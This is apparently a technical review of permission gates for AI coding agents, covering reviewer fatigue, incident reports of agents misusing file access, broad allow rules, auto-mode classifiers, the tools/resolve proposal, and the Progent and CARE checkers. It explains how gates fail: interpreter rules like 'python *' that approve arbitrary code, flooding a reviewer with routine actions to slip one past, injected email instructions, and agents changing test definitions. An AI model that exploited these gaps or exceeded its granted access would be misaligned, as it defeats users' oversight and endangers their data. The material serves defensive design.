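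Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make developers review more closely. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues also found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy approved more actions without close review. Their sample, like that of Salerno and colleagues, consisted of volunteers, so neither study's percentages are reliable estimates for all developers.

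Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) offer an explanation for these answers in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Users have to supervise the agent while trying to finish their own task, which means following its plan and foreseeing what each step might do. When the agent rarely needs correcting, users gradually lose track of what it is doing and are least prepared when it does go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction to the interface and rotating people out of the reviewing role before their attention fades. Rotation suits an organisation with a monitoring team better than a developer working alone.

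### Prompts in reports of real incidents

Public reports of problems also show how approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026 and mostly drawn from the issue trackers of software projects. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness without showing any impact.

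Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without a prompt, often by switching on what developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the user was prompted but couldn't tell from the command shown what would happen to their files. Six reports involved both problems. According to Zhong and colleagues, users accept the risk of running actions without prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

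The counts don't measure how often approval fails. People post about lost files and leaked passwords, not about prompts they read and refused, and nobody knows how many sessions produced the 290 reports. The agent or its harness was usually a cause too. Zhong and colleagues list the model as a cause in 168 reports and the harness in 218, with many reports counted under more than one cause.

### Would fewer prompts mean closer reading?

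If prompts use up attention, a gate that asks less often might catch more. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first `C` prompts, then gets steadily worse. After `n` prompts, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

`r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))`

With `C` set to 25, the simulated reviewer has perfect accuracy for the first 25 prompts, then loses two percentage points with each further prompt until accuracy levels off at 20% after 65. Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases, and varied how many of them the gate sent to the reviewer. When the gate sent all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent 64% of them, 42% got through. Sending even fewer raised that share again, because the gate let too many dangerous actions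 run without review.

An attacker could exploit such a reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the gate prompts the reviewer for 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions produce 44 prompts, 19 more than the reviewer can handle. The reviewer then approves the malicious action about 40% of the time. If the gate prompts for only 26% of routine actions, the attacker has to add around 100 of them to exceed the reviewer's limit.

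As Turan says, these results come from the assumed curve, not from measurements of people. The assumption about a fresh reviewer looks especially optimistic, since Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

We can use Anthropic's figures in the earlier example instead. Suppose one person answers all the prompts from the 1,000 calls in a single session, catching 17% of the harmful calls during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the gate asks about everything, the reviewer catches an average of 0.3 of the five harmful calls. If the gate misses 10% of harmful calls, the reviewer catches an average of 0.5 when it has 10% false positives and 0.8 when it has 1%. The gate with 1% false positives more than doubles what the reviewer catches because it asks less often, even though it misses some harmful calls. But the reviewer still catches fewer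 than one in five, since relieving fatigue can't help much if people don't recognise a dangerous command when they are fresh.

### Yan's study of people outside the software industry

Yan, who ran the test of tool labels described earlier, also ran an experiment that varied the number of prompts. The 113 participants, US residents who didn't work in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's goals required 11, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant proposed reading recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

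Yan compared three designs:

- Under full approval, participants decided on all 18 actions.
- Under model review, a language model had decided beforehand which actions could run. It let eight through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- Under user rules, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Yan had assigned the actions to categories by hand, so labelling errors played no part.

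| Design | Participants | Prompts each | Time spent deciding | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 34 | 18.0 | 142.1 s | 60% | 40.3% |
| Model review | 44 | 10.0 | 120.0 s | 54% | 46.1% |
| User rules | 35 | 10.9 | 128.8 s | 40% | 66.8% |

The time for user rules includes writing them, and the time saved compared with full approval was too uncertain to be reliable. After adjusting for differences between the actions and for the order in which they appeared, Yan found that user rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than full approval. They also blocked about 15 points less than model review, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

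Reviewers did not scrutinize prompts more closely when there were fewer of them. Under full approval, seven of the 18 prompts (39%) concerned overreach. Model review removed eight prompts about actions the task required, which raised that share to 70%. Reviewers approved slightly more of the overreach under model review, though the difference is small enough to be chance. If they had paid more attention to fewer, more relevant prompts, they should have refused more of it.

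Participants spent an average of about 12 seconds on each prompt under model review, compared with eight under full approval. The model had removed many of the easy decisions, which would have raised the average anyway, so the extra time isn't good evidence of closer reading. Decisions on the same seven actions, which are a fairer comparison, didn't improve.

Participants mostly used their rules to put off the decision. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and ten to "allow". For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach without blocking anything the task required. They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, so keeping the decision open was sensible. But when a prompt arrived, they usually approved the action. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead under user rules, participants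 had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It isn't clear why participants who wrote their own rules approved so much more than those under the other designs. Part of the gap may come from who saw the prompts. Someone who had chosen "never" for deletions received no prompt about a deletion, which removes a likely refusal from the count. That can't explain the whole gap, because even if we count every automatic block as a refusal and every automatic run as an approval, 60% of the overreach went ahead under user rules, compared with 40% under full approval. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

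An action can also overreach without causing harm. Of the 109 people prompted to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight, 98 approved it, and many users would welcome such a call from a real assistant. Permanently deleting an old work timesheet is closer to what a risk class should catch. About 35% approved the deletion under full approval, 36% under model review and 59% under user rules, so the pattern was similar for a destructive action, although the timesheet, like the bank account, was fictional.

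The study was too short to test fatigue. Participants answered at most 18 prompts, whereas the low rate among Anthropic's testers came after 50 or more. The proposed actions were also unusually bad, with overreach making up seven of the 18. Nobody in the study saw hundreds of harmless prompts before a harmful one, so the results can't show how a person would respond to a shell that requires approval for every command.

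### Graded alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have had this problem for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software checks it for dangerous interactions with anything the patient already takes, and may interrupt with an alert. The doctor can change the order or override the alert.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to their severity, and the other displayed them all the same way. Across 71,350 alerts from February 2004 to February 2005, prescribers complied with 29% at the first centre and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%.

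At the graded site, the most severe alerts were hard stops, which means that the software refused the order instead of asking about it. The 100% acceptance rate therefore shows that a block works when nobody can click past it, but it isn't evidence that anyone read the alert. The slide *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* gives the same comparison and marks the 100% as a hard stop and the 34% as not a hard stop.

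A gate for an agent can do the same thing by blocking a call instead of asking a reviewer. In the earlier example, a gate with 1% false positives that blocked everything it flagged would stop on average 4.5 of the five harmful calls, compared with 0.8 if it left the decision to a reviewer like Anthropic's testers. It would also block ten harmless calls. If a shell had a worst-case label, the same policy would block every command, so blocking is practical only if the gate distinguishes between calls.

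The middle tier is better evidence about attention because prescribers could still override these alerts. They accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the graded site and 10% at the uniform one. The slide suggests that fewer interruptions left prescribers at the graded site less fatigued. That is plausible, but the hospitals may have differed in many ways besides how their software displayed alerts, and prescribers were not randomly assigned to them.

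*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) examines a change at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, which stopped showing intermediate interaction alerts in January 2014 and kept only the severe ones. The share of medication orders that triggered any kind of alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Among orders that triggered just one alert, the number of interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461 between comparable five-month periods, and prescribers accepted 3.9% of them, up from 2.1%.

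Even that small gain may not reflect closer attention. The researchers couldn't separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period, so prescribers may already have been accepting the severe ones more often. Acceptance of other alerts didn't rise either, as it might have if the quieter system had left prescribers with more attention to spare. It stayed at 7.7% for duplicate-drug warnings and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergy warnings.

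A high severity label doesn't guarantee a response either. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software rated very severe between 2019 and 2021. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Most of the overrides were apparently reasonable, as most approvals of a coding agent's prompts may be.

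The researchers traced the false alarms partly to missing information about the patient, such as measurements of heart rhythm. Without this information, the software can rate a drug combination as very severe even when it is acceptable for that patient. A worst-case label has the same flaw because it ignores the arguments passed to the tool.

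## Labelling by typical use, and the blanket approvals users write

A typical-use label rates a tool's risk by what its calls usually do. If most of an agent's shell commands list files, search text or run tests, the shell gets a low-risk label and the gate lets every command run.

For most calls, that is the correct decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents and had Claude assess each one. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and many of those were presumably intended. The sample covers many different tools, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking Claude's assessments against the underlying data. Even so, harmless calls would remain the norm unless the true share of irreversible calls were many times higher.

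A typical-use label also needs no analysis of individual calls and causes no needless prompts. It may sacrifice little protection, since reviewers prompted for every command catch few of the dangerous ones.

### What the usual call leaves out

The trouble is that the usual call may have little to do with the damage. Suppose a tool receives 1,000 calls. Of these, 990 do no harm, nine cost 10 units each, and one costs 100,000. The total loss is

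`990 × 0 + 9 × 10 + 1 × 100,000 = 100,090`

| Measure | Loss per call |
|---|---|
| Most common | 0 |
| Average | 100.09 |
| Worst | 100,000 |

A typical-use label based on the most common loss is correct for 99% of the calls but wrong for the one call that accounts for 99.9% of the loss.

The average is more informative, because multiplying it by the number of calls gives the total loss. But it is a poor label for the tool, because no call causes a loss close to 100 units. A gate that classed the tool as moderately risky would be too strict with 990 calls and far too lenient with one.

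The average is also hard to estimate by watching the tool. Someone who observes 100 of these calls at random has a 90% chance of not seeing the one with the large loss. If they miss it, they would estimate the average at around 0.09, roughly a thousand times too low. To find the worst loss, they only need to know what the tool can do. But the worst loss doesn't reflect frequency, so it is the same for a tool that destroys a database once in ten calls and one that does so once in ten million.

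Anthropic's study also averages risk, giving each group of similar calls a mean score from 1 to 10. Deploying bug fixes to production web applications scores 3.6, which could mean that all the deployments are moderately risky or that most are safe and a few are disastrous. Anthropic acknowledges that its reassuring averages can hide the riskiest deployments.

### How "don't ask again" becomes a label

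Few developers would declare a shell to be low-risk. Users do it themselves when they tell an agent to stop asking.

When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the user can approve and choose not to be asked again for `npm test *`. Claude Code saves this as an allow rule in the project's settings, and later sessions in the same repository run matching commands without a prompt. Approvals for file edits last only until the session ends, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, saves approved commands to the user's own rules file so that future runs can skip the prompt. CodeBuddy, another coding agent, has a similar option that saves the "most stable prefix" of the command, according to its *Permission Rules*.

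A user who chooses this option has usually seen a few harmless calls and expects the rest to be like them. A typical-use label rests on the same reasoning, but here the sample is very small. Other users may just be tired of clicking. In both cases, the gate then treats every matching call as harmless. If the rule covers all or nearly all of a tool's calls, the user has given the tool blanket approval.

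### How allow rules match calls

How much a user has approved depends on how the rule is worded. In Claude Code, a rule is a tool's name, optionally followed by a pattern in parentheses. The shell tool is called Bash, and an asterisk in the pattern matches any text, including spaces.

| Allow rule | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `Bash(npm test)` | that exact command |
| `Bash(git log *)` | commands that show a project's history |
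| `Bash(git *)` | every command of git, the version-control program, including those that discard work |
| `Bash(python *)` | Python, running any program |
| `Bash` or `Bash(*)` | every shell command |

A shell command can contain several smaller ones. Claude Code splits it at operators such as `&&` and runs it without a prompt only if each part qualifies, so a rule for `git add` doesn't approve `git add . && rm -rf /`. Codex also splits simple chains, but if the text contains variables, wildcards or redirection, it compares the whole script with the rules as a single command. A rule for `git add` then doesn't match, even if `git add` is one of the steps.

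OpenCode, another coding agent, tries to give each saved rule a sensible scope. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode uses a dictionary of about 130 entries, written by a language model, to look up how many words identify a command. The number for git is two, so permanently approving a commit saves a rule for `git commit *`, not all of git.

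Claude Code gives users less control over approvals for tools from Model Context Protocol servers. A user can approve one tool, a group of tools with similar names, or everything on a server, but Anthropic says the software skips any rule in a settings file that adds a pattern in parentheses to the tool's name. Someone who is tired of prompts about reading files through `manage_files` therefore can't write a rule that approves only the reads, because the rule would also cover moving and deleting. The alternative is to write a hook, a small program that checks each call.

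### Why a rule for Python permits nearly anything

Python is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The following command deletes a folder called build:

`python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('build')"`

The rule `Bash(python *)` matches the command because it starts with `python`. Splitting the command doesn't help, since the deletion is inside the quoted text and there is only one shell command. Banning `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't help either, because the command never uses it. An agent can also write the program to a file first, and the command then contains the file's name instead of the code.

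The general reason, according to lecture slides from UT Austin, is that permission rules govern tool calls, "not the processes they start". Once Python is running, it can read files, contact other computers and start other programs without making another tool call. A rule allowing Python is therefore almost as broad as one allowing the entire shell, although it looks much more specific.

Devbox, which sets up development environments, likewise runs whatever command follows `devbox run`, so the rule `Bash(devbox run *)` also approves `devbox run rm -rf build`, which deletes the build folder. The asterisk in the rule `Bash(git * main)` can match a git option that runs a program the agent chooses, so the rule is less restrictive than it looks. Claude Code displays a warning at startup if a rule has an asterisk in that position.

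In Claude Code, no allow rule can approve an `rm` command that the software recognises as deleting the user's home directory or the root of the file system. But the check covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, so a Python program can still delete the same folders.

In Codex, the model can propose a rule when it asks for permission, and OpenAI has tried to stop it from proposing overly broad ones. A code change, *chore(core) Restrict model-suggested rules (#11671)*, hides 46 proposals from users, including `python`, `node`, `bash`, `sudo` and plain `git`. Codex hides only exact matches, so it can still offer a rule for one particular Python program, which is reasonable. The list also has gaps, since it includes the shells `/bin/bash` and `/bin/zsh` but not `/bin/sh`. Rules that users had already saved remain in force.

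### How common broad rules are

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for the shell. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which Anthropic calls "essentially equivalent in practice". The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

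If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, 48% had a rule that permits nearly anything, and hardly anyone had written only narrow rules. If they are shares of the users with a shell rule, about 24% of all users had such a broad rule. The first reading fits the wording better. It would be less surprising that so few users had only narrow rules if "manually created" leaves out rules saved from a prompt, which tend to be narrower.

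Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had bypassed permission prompts altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines very different decisions, since a user who permanently approved `npm test *` counts the same as one who switched off every prompt. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses prompts, which is a clearer sign of blanket approval. Some of those sessions may have run in an isolated environment, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable, but the company doesn't say how many.

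In Anthropic's earlier study, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that is slowly going off course, but it offers little protection against a deletion, which can finish before anyone has read the command.

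### Narrow rules

An allow rule doesn't have to be a typical-use label. If `B` is the set of arguments that a rule matches, the most dangerous call it lets through has the class

`max { class(tool, a) : a in B }`

This applies the worst-case formula to part of a tool. If the worst call a rule allows is low-risk, the rule is a sound label for that part, even if future calls differ from past ones. `Bash(git log *)` nearly meets this standard, but `Bash(python *)` is sound only for a user who would accept any program the agent might write.

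OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the narrow rules the company uses for its own engineers. They allow `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which display proposed code changes on GitHub, and the `get`, `describe` and `logs` commands of `kubectl`, a program for managing servers. These commands only retrieve information, but they can still expose something private. A log may contain a password, so a company worried about leaks might want a stricter rule for `logs`.

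People who write rules by hand can easily misjudge which commands a rule will match. Codex lets them list examples of commands that a rule should and shouldn't match, and tests these when it loads the rule. One of OpenAI's examples shows that a rule for `gh pr view` doesn't match if the agent puts an option between `pr` and `view`. If an allow rule fails to match in this way, the only result is an extra prompt, but if a blocking rule does, the command may run.

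Even a narrow approval pattern can cover varied behaviour. `npm test` runs whatever the project defines as its tests, and an agent that can edit the project can change that definition. Blanket approval of the command is sound only if the user would also accept the results of such a change.

### Why auto mode sets broad rules aside

In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier reviews calls in place of the user. Allow rules normally take effect before a call reaches the classifier. Anthropic explains that with a broad rule in place, the commands most capable of causing damage would never reach the classifier.

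Claude Code ignores some allow rules when a session enters auto mode. Anthropic lists blanket rules for the shell, wildcard rules for interpreters, and rules for package managers' `run` commands, which start scripts defined by the project. Claude Code also ignores allow rules for starting other agents and for Monitor, a tool that runs its commands through the shell. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` still apply.

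Anthropic calls the selection "best-effort" and admits that any such list will be incomplete. For example, before version 2.1.236, Claude Code left Monitor rules active in auto mode, so a user who had approved the whole tool had also approved shell commands that the classifier never reviewed. A list of known interpreters will have the same problem whenever someone writes a rule for an unlisted program that can run other programs.

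Claude Code keeps the broad rules in the user's settings, and they apply again as soon as the session leaves auto mode. If users follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves and switch to manual approval, but still have an allow rule for `python *`, Python commands run without review by them or the classifier. To review those commands, they need to remove the rule first or add one that makes Claude Code ask before running Python, which takes precedence over the allow rule.

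### When the typical case is good enough

A typical-use label is defensible when the worst outcome is small or easy to reverse. Suppose the tool from the earlier calculation runs in a sandbox that limits the loss from any one call to 50 units. The total loss from 1,000 calls falls from 100,090 to 140, or 0.14 per call, and few people would answer 1,000 prompts to prevent that. The worst case is now close to the typical one, so it matters little which one the label describes.

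Codex uses this approach on a user's own computer. The operating system usually confines commands to the current workspace. OpenAI describes a separate approval policy that determines when Codex must ask, for example before it leaves the sandbox or uses the network. Commands can run freely inside the sandbox, and the allow rules apply to those that run outside it.

The limit has to cover every kind of loss that matters. Anthropic recommends bypassing permission prompts only in isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines without internet access. A disposable machine makes deletions harmless, but if it holds customer data and can reach the internet, nobody can undo a leak. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands lets those commands delete the folder the agent is working in, so any work not copied elsewhere is at risk.

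A user who approves all shell commands because the sandbox makes them safe may also be allowing them to run outside it. By default, Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and a broad allow rule can approve the retry without a prompt. Anthropic provides a strict mode that turns these retries off.

For file edits, version control can serve the same purpose as a sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files in the project without consulting the classifier, because the user can review the changes afterwards and restore earlier versions. It makes an exception for files such as `.bashrc`, which a shell runs when it starts. A harmful command added there could run the next time the user opens a terminal, before anyone has reviewed the change, so Claude Code sends such edits to the classifier even if an allow rule matches.

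## Computing a label from the arguments with fixed rules

If someone decides in advance which arguments lead to which risk class, a gate can label each call without a person or a language model reading it. This is easiest when one argument names the operation, as in `manage_files`, where the gate needs only a short lookup table.

| `action` argument | Risk class |
|---|---|
| `read` | read-only |
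| `move` | reversible change |
| `delete` | destructive |
| anything else, or missing | destructive |

When the agent proposes a call, the gate finds the row for the call's `action` and applies the class listed there. The lookup takes almost no time and always returns the same class for the same `action`.

Each row is a worst-case label for one part of the tool, so a correct table never understates a call's danger. The table still lets reads and moves run without a prompt. Splitting the tool into three would have the same effect, except that the model would have to read three definitions instead of one.

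The last row protects the user when the developer adds an action. For example, the gate treats a new `purge` action as destructive until someone adds a row for it. The table doesn't protect the user if an existing action changes, such as when a new version of `move` starts overwriting files.

Sometimes the class depends on a second argument. If `manage_files` had an `overwrite` option, a move with it switched on would belong in the destructive class and need its own row, which is manageable for a few such options.

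The harder problem is deciding who writes the table. A company can write it for its own tools, but a user who has connected an agent to a dozen outside servers would have to learn what every action on them does, which the servers' developers already know, and check again after each update.

### Asking the server before the call

SamMorrowDrums, the account name of Sam Morrow at GitHub, proposed in November 2025 that MCP servers should supply this information themselves. The proposal, SEP-1862, adds a message named `tools/resolve`, which the client sends before the call:

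1. The server announces that it supports `tools/resolve` and marks the tools that use it. Their entries in the tool list still have worst-case annotations.
2. The agent proposes a call. The client sends the tool's name and the intended arguments to the server, which doesn't run the tool yet.
3. The server returns the tool's definition, with annotations that fit those arguments.
4. The client applies its usual approval policy to the new annotations, then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

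Before reading a file with `manage_files`, the client would send this:

`{ "method": "tools/resolve", "params": { "name": "manage_files", "arguments": { "action": "read" }}}`

The returned definition sets `readOnlyHint` to true and `destructiveHint` to false, so a client that trusts the server can skip the prompt. For a deletion, the server would leave `destructiveHint` set to true.

Older clients and servers can ignore the new message, in which case the worst-case annotations still apply. A client can also skip it if it wasn't going to prompt the user anyway, for instance because the user has switched off confirmations for that tool.

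SamMorrowDrums wants to reduce needless prompts and also argues that language models tend to avoid tools marked as destructive. If so, a worst-case label can steer an agent away from a tool that would be safe for the task, even if the user would have approved the call.

The first version of the proposal returned only the annotations. The contributor findleyr feared that the protocol would end up with a separate preliminary check for every kind of information about a call, and suggested a single exchange for all of it. So SamMorrowDrums changed the response to a full tool definition, which could later include access requirements or costs. Access requirements for each call would be useful for GitHub's own server, which would ideally let agents read public repositories without requesting broad access to the user's account. One tool handles both public and private repositories, so the server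 has to request access for both.

Connor Peet of Microsoft liked the proposal overall but asked what a client should do if the full definition it gets back accepts different arguments from the original one. The arguments the client had just sent might then be invalid. Peet suggested leaving out any fields that can't change. He also wondered whether support should be declared for each tool instead of for the server, since a developer may not want to implement it for every tool.

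The extra message also takes time. Under the proposal, servers should answer within milliseconds, but a remote server adds network delay. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, 1,000 calls would take 50 seconds longer. Participants in Yan's study spent about eight seconds on each prompt when they had to approve everything, so preventing seven prompts would offset the delay.

A less obvious drawback is reduced privacy, because the server receives the arguments before any gating decision. If they include a password or the text of a private email, a remote server has that information even if the user refuses the call. In the example above, the client sends only the `action` argument, without a file name. A client could do the same wherever the action alone determines the class.

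The proposal doesn't make servers more trustworthy. gyorgy points out in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer* that a server that lies in its tool list can lie just as easily in `tools/resolve`. A client that ignores annotations from unknown servers would have to ignore the ones returned by `tools/resolve` too.

An honest server, though, can give a better answer than any table the client could write, because it can check whether a move would overwrite a file of the same name at the destination. Another program could still create such a file between the server's answer and the call.

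The proposal found a sponsor and became an official draft on 4 February 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, also lists it as a draft. In late November 2026, the project's index did not list SEP-1862 among its accepted or final proposals. The project's rules require a working prototype and votes from more than half of the core maintainers before a proposal can be accepted. The roadmap gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next release, so `tools/resolve` is unlikely to become part of the standard before then. In the meantime, gyorgy recommends a separate tool for each action.

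### Rules for arguments with many possible values

Arguments such as email addresses and file paths have too many possible values to list in a table, unlike an `action` argument, which has only a few. A rule can instead test a condition, such as whether every recipient belongs to the user's company. Younesi's example of a bulk delete would need a rule that checks whether the call includes a filter.

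*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for such rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can require particular values or text patterns in the arguments. If no rule matches a call, Progent blocks it.

In the Progent paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email, which are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. Progent's rules let the agent read the 20 most recent emails and post to that one Slack account. One of the 20 emails contains a malicious instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent tries to obey, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows it to send email. The agent receives an error message and goes on to post the summary.

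These rules determine whether a call belongs to the user's task, so they deal with authorisation more than danger. Progent would block a harmless read that the task doesn't need, but could allow a deletion that the task does need. A gate that uses risk classes can test the same conditions and assign a class instead of allowing or blocking the call.

Writing rules for every task by hand would be tedious, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, compares the proposed rules with the current ones. Progent adopts the proposed rules automatically unless they allow a call that the current rules block. In that case, either a person decides whether to approve the change, or a setting accepts or rejects all such changes.

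On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Only 6% of rule changes in that test needed approval. That would mean few approval requests, but each is hard to judge, because a request to allow Slack messages that the task requires looks much like a request to allow email that an attacker wants. Both arise from something the agent has just read.

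When people write the rules themselves, the protection depends on how well they write them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists this as a main limitation of Progent, whose guarantees hold only if the rules are correct and complete.

### Why shell commands are harder

A rule about recipients is easy to check because the argument contains only addresses. For a shell command, the gate has to work out which programs the shell will start, with which options and on which files.

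The simplest method is to search the text for words that suggest a change. *Before the First Edit?* (2026), a study of when coding agents receive guidance, tested such a rule on 19 shell commands known to have changed a file, and the rule flagged only eight. A second rule, which flagged every call to a tool that can write, caught all 19, but it also flagged the reads just before and after them because those reads used the same shell. The commands were selected for another purpose, so eight in 19 is not an estimate of how such rules perform in general.

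To do better than either rule, the gate has to analyse the command's parts.

### How CARE scores a command

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that computes a command's label mostly with fixed rules and consults a language model only when the rules leave the answer unclear. CARE first rewrites the command in a standard form, without running it, so that different ways of writing the same command look alike. A parser then separates the program names, options, file paths and operators. If the parser fails on a command that contains high-risk terms, CARE refuses the command.

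CARE then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. The first depends on the type of command, which CARE looks up in a list of about 250 program names. The table shows some of the types.

| Type of command | Score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads | 0.00 | `ls`, `cat` |
| Writes ordinary files | 0.15 | `cp`, `mkdir` |
| Not in the list | 0.35 | |
| Transfers data over a network | 0.40 | `curl`, `rsync` |
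| Writes to system folders | 0.70 | |
| Changes privileges or permissions | 0.75 | `sudo`, `chmod` |
| Destroys data | 1.00 | `mkfs`, `shred` |

Certain options and targets raise this score, up to a maximum of 1. For example, `chmod` gets a higher score if it gives every user full access to a file.

The second score depends on which files the command uses and whether it reads or writes them. Files in the project's folder score 0 for both reading and writing. Most files in system folders such as `/etc` score 0.10 for reading and 0.70 for writing. Stored credentials score 0.85 even for reading, since anyone who can read a password can steal it. If a command uses several files, the highest score counts.

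For the third score, CARE compares the command with 139 patterns of known dangerous commands, 92 of them from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It multiplies each pattern's confidence value by a weight for the pattern's source, which is 1.00 for MITRE's patterns and 0.60 for 16 that the researchers wrote themselves. CARE again uses the highest result as the score.

The last score is for the command's structure. Passing one ordinary program's output to another scores 0.05, while passing text straight to an interpreter, which would run it as code, scores 1.00.

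CARE adds the scores with fixed weights:

`total = 0.3 × type + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure`

CARE allows a command with a total below 0.15 and refuses one with a total of 0.35 or more. Commands with totals in between need further checking.

### Three commands worked through

The command `cat /etc/os-release` displays the operating system's name and version. The command `echo X >> /etc/profile` adds a line to a file that shells read when a user logs in, so it can affect every user of the computer. Both commands involve a file in `/etc`, but only the second modifies its file. The third command in the table uses `rsync` to copy a finished program to another machine.

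| Command | Type | Path | Pattern | Structure | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cat /etc/os-release` | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | runs |
| `echo X >> /etc/profile` | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 | refused |
| `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/` | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.345 | unclear |

The first two rows apply CARE's published scores and assume, for illustration, that neither command matches a pattern. A match would only raise the total, so CARE would refuse the second command either way. The third row is a worked example from Liu and colleagues. Its total is `0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345`, just below the refusal threshold.

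For an unclear command, CARE first checks whether any one piece of evidence is strong enough to justify refusal, such as a close match with a catalogued pattern, a high score for a dangerous type of command, a write to a protected file, or any access to stored credentials. This check is needed because each of the main scores has a weight of only 0.3 in the total. A command that displays a stored password scores 0.85 for its path and 0 for its type, so if nothing else counts against it, its total is 0.255, which is too low for CARE to refuse it without the first check.

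If the evidence isn't that strong, CARE passes the command, its total and the patterns it matched to a language model. The model must answer "safe" or "dangerous", with instructions to choose "dangerous" when in doubt. It answered "safe" for the `rsync` command, and CARE let the command run.

### What CARE catches and misses

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands. The 220 dangerous ones came mostly from public collections of simulated attacks, and most of the 329 safe ones came from a collection of shell commands with English descriptions. CARE had an F1 score of 85.64% and a false-positive rate of 0.91%, and averaged 2.32 milliseconds per command.

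The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged commands that are dangerous, with recall, the share of dangerous commands that the gate flags. CARE's precision is about 98%, which raises its F1 score above its recall. It flagged 167 of the 220 dangerous commands (75.91%) and let the rest through.

Other rule-based checkers missed more.

| Method | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands flagged | Mean time |
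|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.27% | 0.00% | 0.01 ms |
| Checker with four layers of rules | 57.27% | 0.30% | 0.02 ms |
| CARE without the language model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with the language model | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

The language model had little effect. Of the 117 unclear commands, the extra check refused 94 and the model refused another 20. The model cleared the other three, all harmless uses of `rsync`. This cut false positives from six to three, a difference that is not statistically significant.

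Among the fixed rules, those about the type of command mattered most. Without them, the version of CARE that doesn't use a language model caught 42.27% of the dangerous commands. It caught 52.73% without the path scores, 60.91% without the patterns and 73.18% without the structure score.

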